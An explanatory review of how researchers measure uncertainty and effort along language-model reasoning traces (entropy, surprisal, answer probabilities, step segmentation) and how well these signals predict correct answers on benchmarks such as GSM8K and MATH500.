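# Step-by-step uncertainty and effort in language-model reasoning traces

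## What can be measured while a language model reasons?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many current models write intermediate text before they answer a question, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. At each point in a trace, researchers can compute how uncertain the model is about its next word or its eventual answer, and estimate how much computation it is using. Plotted from the first step to the last, these values form a curve called a trajectory. Researchers use trajectories to predict whether an answer will be right, to stop a model that has already reached its answer, and to look for reasoning that has gone wrong. Most published experiments use open models of 0.5 to 120 billion parameters on questions with one checkable answer, often school or competition mathematics, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended work and the largest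 commercial models.

### Tokens, layers and traces

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The older model GPT-2, for instance, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t" (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model processes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and an output matrix turns the last layer's activations into the probabilities.

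Some models write a trace because the prompt asks them to work step by step. Developers also train models to do so with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The resulting models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that this training rewards a correct final answer regardless of whether the trace is valid. The reward also doesn't guarantee that the trace is faithful, meaning that its text reflects the computation that determined the answer.

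### Surprisal and entropy

Most of the measurements are based on two formulas from *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026). Both give values in nats when the logarithms are natural.

The surprisal of an outcome *x* is −log *p*(*x*). A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. Entropy is the average surprisal over all outcomes, *H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*). Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, the entropy is 0.13 nats.

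Surprisal measures how unlikely the chosen token was, while entropy measures how spread out the probabilities were before the choice. In the 97/3 case the entropy is low, but if the software draws the unlikely token, that token's surprisal is 3.51 nats. Neither formula uses the correct answer, so a model that puts 97% on a wrong answer has the same entropy as one that puts 97% on the right one.

### One problem, three quantities

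Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. It splits the product into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, calculates 340 and 68, then adds them. The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

At the end of the second step, the next token might be "So", "Now", "Then" or "Adding", each with a probability of 25%, so next-token uncertainty is 1.39 nats. But all four words lead to the same sum. If the model had to answer at this point, it would give 408 with a probability of 97% and 398 with a probability of 3%, so answer uncertainty is only 0.13 nats. Effort is a separate quantity, which can be estimated by settling depth, the first layer at which the prediction comes close to the final one. If the model has 32 layers and the four words already share the probability evenly at layer 9, the settling depth is 9, and by this estimate the token took little effort.

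In the middle of the first step, just after "17 × 24 = 17 ×", the pattern could be reversed. The next token, "20", might have a probability of 98% (entropy 0.10 nats) but settle only at layer 27, while the answer is still uncertain, with 40% on 408 and 20% on each of three wrong numbers (1.33 nats). Trace length, the other common estimate of effort, can also grow without any change in answer uncertainty. A model that reaches 408 and then derives it again by three other routes may write four times as many tokens.

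Next-token uncertainty is available at every token without extra work, but answer uncertainty is harder to measure because the model has not answered yet. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) samples five short continuations, called rollouts, from each partial trace, extracts the final number from each, and computes the entropy of the five answers. Five rollouts give only a coarse estimate, because the entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.50 if one differs, with no possible value in between. For the model above, whose true value is 0.13, the method would return 0 about 86% of the time and 0.50 most of the rest.

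*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes a more direct method, which stops the reasoning early and asks the model to answer from the partial trace alone. Grünefeld and colleagues instead use a second pass at each earlier point in the trace to compute how probable the model's final answer already was. Their method needs the finished trace, so it suits later analysis better than live monitoring.

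### Surprisal as a measure of human effort

The idea of using probability to measure effort comes from research on how people read. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed surprisal as a word-by-word measure of a reader's cognitive effort. The standard example is "the horse raced past the barn fell". Readers take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn", but "fell" forces another reading, in which the horse fell after someone raced it past the barn. Hale used a parser that keeps every grammatical analysis open at once, with rule probabilities estimated from 500 parsed sentences. At "fell", the probability of the words so far drops more than tenfold, which is a surprisal of over 2.3 nats. On this account, the reader's effort is the work of discarding the analyses that the new word rules out.

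Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. Levy took effort to be the size of the change in a reader's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. A new word rules out some structures and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by the same factor, one divided by the word's probability. The logarithm of that factor is both the size of the change and the word's surprisal. For example, a word with a probability of 25% makes each remaining structure four times as likely, a change of 1.39 nats.

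In a footnote to the same paper, Levy distinguishes a word's surprisal from how much the word reduces uncertainty about the sentence, and notes that the two "need not be related". In a reasoning trace, too, an odd turn of phrase can have high surprisal without changing uncertainty about the answer.

Psycholinguists still disagree about how much surprisal explains. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that, under mild conditions, for any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model fits it. The theory therefore predicts nothing until someone chooses the language model on independent grounds. Cotterell also cites a series of studies in which, beyond a certain size, larger models predicted reading times worse, which counts against the natural choice of the model that predicts text best.

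In studies of human readers, effort has its own measures, such as reading time, and surprisal is a hypothesis about what drives it. A standard language model does not slow down at a hard word. It runs each token through the same layers whether it had given that token a probability of 99% or 1%. In a reasoning trace, surprisal is therefore best treated as a measure of uncertainty, and effort has to be estimated separately.

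### Looking inside the layers

The logit lens reads a provisional prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's output matrix there instead of at the end. In a 12-layer model, it might give "attic" a probability of 10% at layer 6 and 60% at layer 12. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) used it on three small models and about 3,000 unfinished sentences for which people had supplied the last word. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probability of the expected words changed sharply between the second-last layer and the last. In Pythia, it rose gradually. The researchers think the likely cause is the geometry of Pythia's word representations. If so, a prediction may settle at a late layer because of how the model stores words, and this may have little to do with how hard the word was, so comparing settling depths between models is risky.

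A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A researcher might label 1,000 steps by whether the trace ended in a correct answer, train the probe on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. If it gets 150 right, its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing when the labels are evenly split. Accuracy above guessing shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

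### Scoring a signal

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If a method gives each of 100 answers a confidence of 80% but only 60 are right, its calibration error is 0.20. Zhao converted the average log-probability of the tokens in each step into a confidence that the final answer would be right, using 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

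That rise may be due as much to which problems produce long traces as to anything that happens within a trace. The formula gave all 300 problems a first-step confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 63% of them, so the first figure is roughly the difference between 0.81 and 0.63. At later steps, confidence hardly changed but accuracy did, and only the longer traces have an eighth step.

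AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a score puts the correct trace above the incorrect one in eight out of ten random pairs, its AUROC is 0.8, and guessing gives 0.5. Only the order counts, so halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Grünefeld and colleagues fed features of the uncertainty curve to a simple classifier and reached 0.807 on GSM8K with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. With the same model, the method reached only 0.519, close to guessing, on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

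### Cutting a trace into steps

A trajectory is made up of steps, but the field has no agreed definition of a step, as Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES*. The most common rule is to split the text at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits at a blank line only if a sentence has just ended, which helps keep code and multi-line algebra in one piece. Zhao splits at markers such as "Step 3:", which the model can be prompted to write, and uses sentences or line breaks where there are no markers.

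Other rules split a trace at phrases that signal a transition. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, on 545 traces, 91.5% of the steps from one such rule matched a segmentation by the language model GPT-5 Mini. Nearly all the mismatches were steps that the rule had left too long. The comparison measures only how well the two methods agree, and *Reasoning Jury* warns that a language model's cuts vary between runs and that the model may alter the text as it cuts.

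The rule for splitting a trace into steps changes the curve, sometimes drastically. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, set out to reproduce Zhao's results. The prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the software split traces only at blank lines, a mismatch Cochran calls a defect in the protocol. Mistral-7B often followed the prompt and left no blank lines. In a sample of its traces, the median was 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 under a rule that split at every line break. For Qwen2.5-7B, the medians were 7 and 25. A trajectory needs at least two points, so the study also had to exclude 14.0% of Mistral's GSM8K problems, while it excluded none for a third model.

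The number of steps matters because many analyses test the shape of the curve, for example whether entropy falls at every step. Suppose entropy has an independent 80% chance of falling at each boundary. A trace cut into 2 points then passes the test 80% of the time, one cut into 8 points passes 21% of the time, and one cut into 25 points almost never passes. On GSM8K, 69.3% of Mistral's trajectories passed and 56.3% of Qwen's did, although Qwen was far more accurate. Cochran attributes part of that gap to Mistral's shorter trajectories. An eight-step limit, imposed to save cost, distorted the measurements of longer traces. About half of Qwen's traces on the harder MATH-500 problems had at least eight steps, and their last point combined everything that remained.

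A measure can stop detecting differences when traces are cut into very large pieces. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, borrow from psycholinguistics the idea that speakers spread information evenly. They count sudden jumps, defined as changes between neighbouring steps that lie more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. As a check, they cut the traces again into windows of 2,048 tokens. Accuracy was then identical whether they chose the traces with the fewest jumps or the most, for all nine pairs of model and benchmark. However, a set of ten or fewer changes can never contain one that lies more than three standard deviations from the set's average, so no trace under about 22,500 tokens could register a jump in such windows. This would explain the identical results, which the paper treats as a sign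 of robustness.

Each step also needs a single value. Gwak and colleagues average next-token entropy over all the tokens in the step, whereas *ETR* (2026) uses the entropy at the boundary, just before the next step begins. In the multiplication example, entropy might average 0.05 nats over the digits of the second step but be 1.39 nats at the boundary after it. Both values are legitimate, but plotting them would produce very different curves.

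Psycholinguists face the same difficulty with words. Kiegeland and colleagues argue that surprisal is well defined only relative to a chosen unit. In their test on eye-tracking data from 46 readers, surprisal improved predictions of reading time for word-like units but did not significantly improve them for single characters.

### What access each measurement needs

| Access | What it makes possible |
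|---|---|
| Text of the trace | Length, number of steps, type of each step |
| Output probabilities | Surprisal and next-token entropy |
| Internal activations | Logit lens, settling depth, probes |
| Resampling from a partial trace | Rollouts, forced answers, answer uncertainty |

Even the text of the trace, the first row of the table, is not always available. Belkhiter and colleagues, whose method labels steps from the text alone, left out closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (both since superseded) because these gave users summaries instead of the raw trace. In the second row, surprisal needs only the probability of the token that appeared, but exact entropy needs the whole distribution, so it can only be approximated when a service returns just the few most likely tokens. Some measures need more than the table lists. Grünefeld and colleagues also estimate how much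 a prediction would shift if the model's parameters were slightly different, which requires the weights and a gradient calculation at every token.

Resampling requires the ability to restart the model from the middle of its own trace, but not access to the model's internals. The computation needed grows with the number of steps. Zhao puts the method's use at about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth of what a vote among 40 complete traces uses. Those traces were short, averaging 4.9 steps. By Cochran's count, a 40-step trace would need roughly 205 continuations. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* handles traces of 50 to 70 steps by testing only about 30 evenly spaced points. In a 70-step trace, this can place the first correct answer up to three steps too late.

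## How does uncertainty about the next token change over a trace?

On average, uncertainty about the next token falls over a trace, and it usually falls further when the trace ends in a correct answer. The decline is uneven because uncertainty is near zero for most tokens but high for a minority, often connecting words such as "wait" or "since". The overall curve therefore predicts fairly well whether an answer will be right, but a single spike is weak evidence of where a mistake occurred.

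### Measures that use the model's probabilities

The simplest measure is mean log-probability, (1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of the *n* tokens it wrote. It is the average surprisal with the sign reversed, so values closer to zero mean more confidence. One weakness is that repetitive text can score as confident because it is easy to predict. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) tested perplexity, which ranks responses in the same order as mean log-probability, on competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself or run on too long, tended to receive high confidence scores.

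Entropy, by contrast, takes in the probability of every token that the model could have written next. Kang and colleagues propose another measure that uses the whole distribution, which they call self-certainty:

−(1/*nV*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(*V* · *pᵢⱼ*)

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. The value is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probabilities become less even. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so the result depends mostly on how close to zero the model sets the probabilities of the thousands of tokens it would never write.

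Kang and colleagues compared the measures by sampling 64 responses to each question in LiveBench-Math, a set of recent mathematics problems, and selecting the response each measure rated most confident. Accuracy kept improving up to 64 responses with self-certainty, but leveled off or declined after 16 with the other measures, which also favored longer responses. Still, with 32 responses per question, selecting by self-certainty was correct 22.0% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a majority vote over the same responses and 17.7% for taking the first usable response.

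The chosen-token variance, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the probability *p* of the token the model wrote. It is zero when *p* is 1 and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Grünefeld and colleagues use it to measure how concentrated the model's probability is on one token.

Entropy and variance can rank the same two situations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 others. The entropy is 0.79 nats, of which the leading token contributes 0.095 and the other 100 contribute 0.691. If the model writes the leading token, the variance is 0.09. If two tokens instead have a probability of 0.5 each, like a coin flip, the entropy is lower, at 0.69 nats, but the variance is at its maximum of 0.25. Self-certainty, like entropy, ranks the coin flip as the more certain case. In a toy vocabulary of 101 tokens, it is 2.2 in the 0.9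 case and 6.7 for a near coin flip in which the other 99 tokens share a probability of 0.001.

A long tail of unlikely tokens can add more to entropy than one might expect. Grünefeld and colleagues give an example of low entropy in which one token has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05 is spread over 49,999 tokens. The entropy in that example is 0.74 nats, which is more than for two equally likely tokens. Variance can mislead in a different way because it is symmetric around a probability of 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.1 has the same variance, 0.09, as one with a probability of 0.9. If a model picked one of 50 equally likely tokens, the variance would be only 0.02, which could be mistaken for firm commitment.

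### Estimating what the model has not learned

None of these formulas separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the odds are known, as when someone flips a coin they know is fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Someone who has flipped a coin only three times doesn't know whether it is fair, and more flips would reduce that uncertainty.

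For a language model, epistemic uncertainty is how much a prediction would vary across all the parameter settings that the training data leave plausible. Training produces only one setting. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate the variation from that one setting in three steps:

1. Near the trained parameters θ\*, they approximate the probability as *p*(θ) ≈ *p*(θ\*) + *g*ᵀ(θ − θ\*). The gradient *g* lists how fast the probability changes as each parameter changes.
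2. The variance of this approximation is *g*ᵀΣ*g*, where Σ is a matrix describing how uncertain each parameter is and how the uncertainties are related.
3. Σ is out of reach for a large model whose training data are not public, so they assume that all parameters are equally uncertain and unrelated to each other. Up to a constant, the variance is then ‖*g*‖², the sum of the squared entries of the gradient.

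For example, with two parameters and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the estimate is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The estimate is near zero when small changes to the parameters would barely change the prediction.

The assumption in the third step is strong. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier checked it on small artificial classification problems, where they could sample plausible parameter settings directly, and found rank correlations with the reference values from 0.44 to 0.99. On a nonlinear regression problem, a version that estimates Σ did clearly better. In a separate test of model size, agreement dipped for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. They expect the assumption to hold for language models, which are at least several hundred times larger, but acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

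The estimate also did poorly at predicting whether language models answered factual questions correctly. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, its AUROC averaged 0.52 over four models. A model's uncertainty can be as low for a wrong fact as for a right one. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the estimate reached 0.55 alone and 0.63 combined with the chosen-token variance, the best result of any method tested on that benchmark. The estimate's scale also differs between models in an unknown way. A classifier trained on three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth, and sometimes worse.

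### Predicting correctness from the whole curve

Grünefeld and colleagues used entropy, chosen-token variance and the gradient estimate to measure uncertainty in the reasoning traces of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At every token, they computed each measure for both the next token and the model's eventual final answer, which gives six curves per trace. They summarized each curve with five features: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace; the slope of a straight line fitted to it; and how closely it follows that line (*r*²). They call the resulting 30 numbers an uncertainty trace profile.

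Each model wrote one trace per problem and always chose its most likely token. The researchers dropped traces that never produced a final answer, including about 10% of the traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, the two models trained specifically to reason. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict from the profile whether the answer was right, and tested it on problems not used in training. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of self-certainty.

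| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile worked for all five models on GSM8K, but on ProntoQA it performed close to chance for two of them, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. ProntoQA contains unlikely words by design, which may add uncertainty unrelated to the logic. Grünefeld and colleagues also note that GSM8K is old enough to be in the models' training data, so the weaker ProntoQA results may be the better guide to unfamiliar problems.

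Most of the 30 features add little. With Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, the five features of the next-token entropy curve alone reached 0.788, against 0.807 for all 30. With Llama 3.1 on ProntoQA, the same five reached 0.811, slightly more than all 30. With Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the most useful curve was the next-token gradient estimate, at 0.778. The answer curves were generally weaker than the next-token curves.

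The classifier also worked on unfinished traces. With features from only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801. But solutions to grade-school problems are short, so 300 tokens may be most of the solution for models that don't write long traces. The classifier relied mainly on the level of uncertainty early in a trace, and more on the slope and *r*² as the trace grew longer.

Each model wrote only one trace per problem, so these results can't separate the effects of bad reasoning from those of hard problems. A hard problem may raise uncertainty from the first line and also make a wrong answer more likely, in which case the classifier would partly be detecting difficulty.

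*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this by comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. The paper uses 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. On 88% of the 463 problems that had both correct and incorrect responses, the incorrect ones had higher mean entropy, and the median increase was 84%, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Across the pooled responses to all problems, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746, close to the results for profiles on GSM8K.

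### The shape of correct and incorrect curves

In all five models, most kinds of uncertainty were higher in incorrect traces from beginning to end. Grünefeld and colleagues contradict themselves about the decline in uncertainty, which they describe as steeper for correct traces in their abstract but steeper for incorrect traces in their discussion. The results for individual models support the abstract, since uncertainty almost always fell less in incorrect traces. The exception is the next-token gradient estimate, which fell more steeply in the incorrect traces of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.

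Whether correct traces are more or less linear than incorrect ones depends on the model, although the abstract and the discussion both describe them as less linear. In Llama 3.1, correct traces followed a straight line more closely than incorrect ones on almost every measure. In the models trained to reason, incorrect traces were more linear. The researchers suggest that these models converge smoothly on a wrong answer. The five models also differ in size and family, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning training causes the difference. A monitor that treats an irregular curve as a warning would need a different rule for each model.

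The two versions of the gradient estimate also differed in opposite directions, with the next-token estimate higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones and the final-answer estimate lower. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret a low gradient estimate as a sign that the training data support a prediction well. On that reading, the steps in incorrect traces have less support in the training data than those in correct traces, while the wrong final answers have more.

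For example, suppose pens cost $2 for three, the first three are free, and a customer takes 12, so the right answer is $6. A model might write something confused about the free pens and then answer $8. Its steps are unusual, but $8 is the right answer to the ordinary version of the problem, without free pens, which is probably common in training data.

A simpler possible explanation for the low answer estimate is that the model gives its eventual wrong answer a low probability for much of the trace. The gradient of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm, so the estimate shrinks toward zero when the target is improbable. The estimate could therefore be low regardless of what the training data contained. The higher answer entropy in the same incorrect traces fits this explanation too.

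The answer estimate was also a weak predictor, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.68 when used alone on GSM8K. The next-token version reached 0.74 to 0.78 for four of the models and 0.55 for Qwen 3.

### Why uncertainty gathers at a few words

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, about that of a coin flip.

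The frequent tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly connectors, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. After "17 × 20 =" or in the middle of a word, only one continuation makes sense. At the start of a sentence, the model could continue the calculation, check it or try another method, and it could word each in several ways.

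Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks. To test whether these tokens steer the reasoning, they varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. They changed it separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy much more at the high-entropy tokens than at the others. Raising it also worked substantially better at the high-entropy tokens, while raising it at the others could turn the text into nonsense.

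This is good evidence that the high-entropy tokens matter as a group. It doesn't show that each one is a real decision, since the competing words may all lead to the same calculation, as in the multiplication example.

Several later studies found the same concentration. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and transition words dominated the remaining 40%. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) looked only at stretches where most tokens were in the top 5% by entropy, and transition words were frequent there too.

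*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares next-token entropy with attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the earlier text. Words like "Maybe" and "Wait" often had high next-token entropy but low attention entropy, and the two measures generally peaked at different points. A model can therefore be very uncertain about the next word while attending mostly to a small part of the earlier text.

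Because of this concentration, a step's average uncertainty depends on its length. Suppose that each step opens with a connector at 1.39 nats and that every other token has 0.01. A 10-token step then averages 0.15 nats and a 50-token step averages 0.04. The short step looks almost four times as uncertain, although each step contains only one uncertain token. If a model writes longer steps toward the end of its trace, a curve of step averages will fall for that reason alone.

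Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar words using a different measure in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They estimated how strongly the model's activations at each token depend statistically on its activations for the correct answer. In six reasoning models working on competition mathematics, this value was mostly low and stable, with sudden peaks at no more than 5% of tokens. The activations at the peaks mostly corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The peaks were weaker in versions of the models without reasoning training.

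When Qian and colleagues blocked the model from writing these words, accuracy dropped considerably, while blocking the same number of other tokens made little difference. This may be because the activations at these words carry information the model needs, or because a model that can't write "Wait" checks its work less often. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A peak in this measure also isn't necessarily a peak in next-token entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, while this measure tracks the correct answer and can't be computed without it.

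### Even steps and uneven traces

Gwak and colleagues measure how evenly entropy is spread across the steps of a trace, both locally and globally. They call a trace locally even if it has few sudden jumps in entropy between neighboring steps. For global evenness, they rescale the step entropies so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and look for low variance. On hard problems, they found that correct traces tended to be locally even but globally uneven. This differs from the psycholinguistic idea that speakers spread information evenly, which suggests that good traces should be even in both ways.

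They sampled five traces per problem and used one of the measures to choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen trace was correct on the 2025 AIME, averaged over three runs.

| Trace chosen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 40% | 67% |
| Fewest jumps | 53% | 69% |
| Most jumps | 27% | 63% |
| Highest variance | 52% | 70% |
| Lowest variance | 33% | 66% |

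The differences are large for the DeepSeek model. For Qwen3-8B they are small, given that the competition has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On another competition, BRUMO 2025, choosing the highest variance with Qwen3-8B gave 61%, below the 68% average of all traces.

The two findings overlap more than the terms suggest, because a single burst of entropy can make a trace both locally uneven and globally even. A trace of 20 steps whose entropy falls evenly from 0.5 to 0.1 nats has no jumps and a rescaled variance of 0.092. Inserting one step with an entropy of 1.5 nats in the middle adds two jumps, one up and one down, but lowers the variance to 0.040, because rescaling squeezes all the other steps into the bottom of the range. Both findings would follow if incorrect traces simply contained more isolated bursts. Length may also contribute, since longer traces have more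 steps at which a jump can occur, and the low-variance traces that Gwak and colleagues inspected were often needlessly long.

The pattern also reversed on easy problems. On the easiest level of MATH500, Qwen3-8B was right in 98% of the traces with the most jumps and 93% of those with the fewest, a difference of only a handful of problems. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the traces with the fewest jumps were right 67.7% of the time, compared with an average of 64.0%, but those with the highest variance scored slightly below average. Evenness may therefore help choose among traces on hard mathematics, but it is not a general sign of good reasoning.

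### Why one step reveals so little

If uncertainty falls more in correct traces, it might also fall more at correct steps. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InfoDensity* using ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They ran five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters over the solutions, averaged the next-token entropy in each step, and calculated how much it had dropped since the previous step. They then compared this drop at correct steps and first wrong steps.

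The drop in entropy separated correct from incorrect solutions about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. The average drop differed between the two groups by at most 0.12 standard deviations. The full entropy curves did differ, however, and correct solutions ended with lower average entropy than incorrect ones in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The decline was weak for the two Qwen3 models on two of the datasets. *ERR+* (2026) also reports sharper average declines in correct traces on mathematics problems, but its curves are smoothed, which hides individual jumps.

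The test by Wei and colleagues is limited because the models scored solutions that other models had written. A model's entropy on its own text may be more informative. But the whole curves came from the same solutions, so this limitation can't fully explain why only the single steps failed.

This is partly because subtracting each step's entropy from the next step's removes any constant difference between solutions. If entropy stays at 0.5 nats throughout an incorrect solution and at 0.3 throughout a correct one, the level distinguishes them, but the step-to-step change is zero in both.

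Averaging over tokens also helps the whole curve separate correct traces from incorrect ones. Suppose that the two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation at each token. One token then gives an AUROC of 0.53. If the noise were independent from token to token, the average over 100 tokens would differ by one standard deviation, for an AUROC of 0.76. Real tokens are not independent, so the gain is smaller. Differences in difficulty between problems can also help the whole curve separate the two groups, but they don't help to find the bad step within one solution.

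By contrast, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares the level of entropy across the segments of a trace and reports a brief rise around the point where the reasoning first fails, then higher entropy in the invalid segments that follow. The difference between valid and invalid segments was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). This conflicts with the null result less than it may seem to, because the level can carry information that the change lacks, and with enough segments even a small difference between heavily overlapping groups is significant. Showing how often the rise identifies the right segment would require an AUROC for the level at the first error.

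### What a spike can locate

A spike in next-token entropy reliably marks a point where the model could have continued in several ways, but it does not show whether the choice mattered or whether the model chose badly. A single spike also predicts wrong answers less well than the mean entropy of the response. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746 for wrong answers, compared with 0.724 for the largest rise from one token to the next and 0.677 for the highest entropy in the response.

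In one case that Grünefeld and colleagues examined, uncertainty spiked at the model's error, but the spikes alone would not have been enough to find it. Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one event is than two odd rolls of a die in a row. It correctly calculated 50% for the first event and 25% for the two odd rolls, considered both the difference and the ratio, and settled on the ratio, which gave 200% instead of the expected 25%. At that point, around token 500, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its local average. But the largest spikes were at the opening of the trace and at the heading "Final Answer", and there were many other peaks before the error. In a correct trace for a variant of the same problem, the signal also peaked where the model settled on the difference.

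Entropy may also peak only after an unstable choice has influenced several later tokens, as Ding and colleagues point out. To repair a response, their method finds the highest peak, looks up to five tokens back for the sharpest rise, moves to a nearby boundary such as a punctuation mark, and has the model rewrite everything from there. Adding these rewrites to a procedure that restarts at random points raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 72.6% to 77.6%. The researchers don't claim that their method finds the cause of an error. A restart can help without starting exactly at the error, as long as it starts early enough to discard it.

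*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for single tokens after which the estimated chance of reaching the correct answer drops. This is a more direct way to find harmful tokens, but it requires knowing the correct answer.

The absence of spikes doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of models that can use tools, found long incorrect traces with low average entropy. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether or not the final answer was right.

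Errors that a model makes consistently may be the hardest to detect from entropy. In the MATH500 experiment, wrong responses had lower entropy on problems the model rarely solved than on problems it usually solved. If a model has learned a wrong formula and writes it every time, there may be no spike in entropy.

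## How sure is the model of its final answer at each step?

Researchers estimate how sure a model is of its final answer either by interrupting the trace and forcing an immediate answer, or by letting the model finish the trace several times and counting the answers it reaches. Early in a trace the two methods can disagree widely, because a model that has to answer at once can't write out the calculations it still needs. Letting the model finish gives a better idea of which answer the trace will reach, but it can take hundreds or even thousands of times as much compute as the trace itself. With either method, answer entropy reflects only how much the answers agree, so it can fall steadily while the model switches from one answer to another.

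### Forcing an immediate answer

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researchers cut the trace after each step, add an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. They also do this once before any reasoning, so a ten-step trace gives eleven provisional answers.

With multiple-choice questions, measuring how sure the model is of its final answer takes little compute and no sampling. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length, had the model write one more token, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. If A has a probability of 70% and B, C and D have 10% each, the answer entropy is 0.94 nats. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers were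 right 31% to 42% of the time before any reasoning, depending on the model, and 49% to 73% after the full trace.

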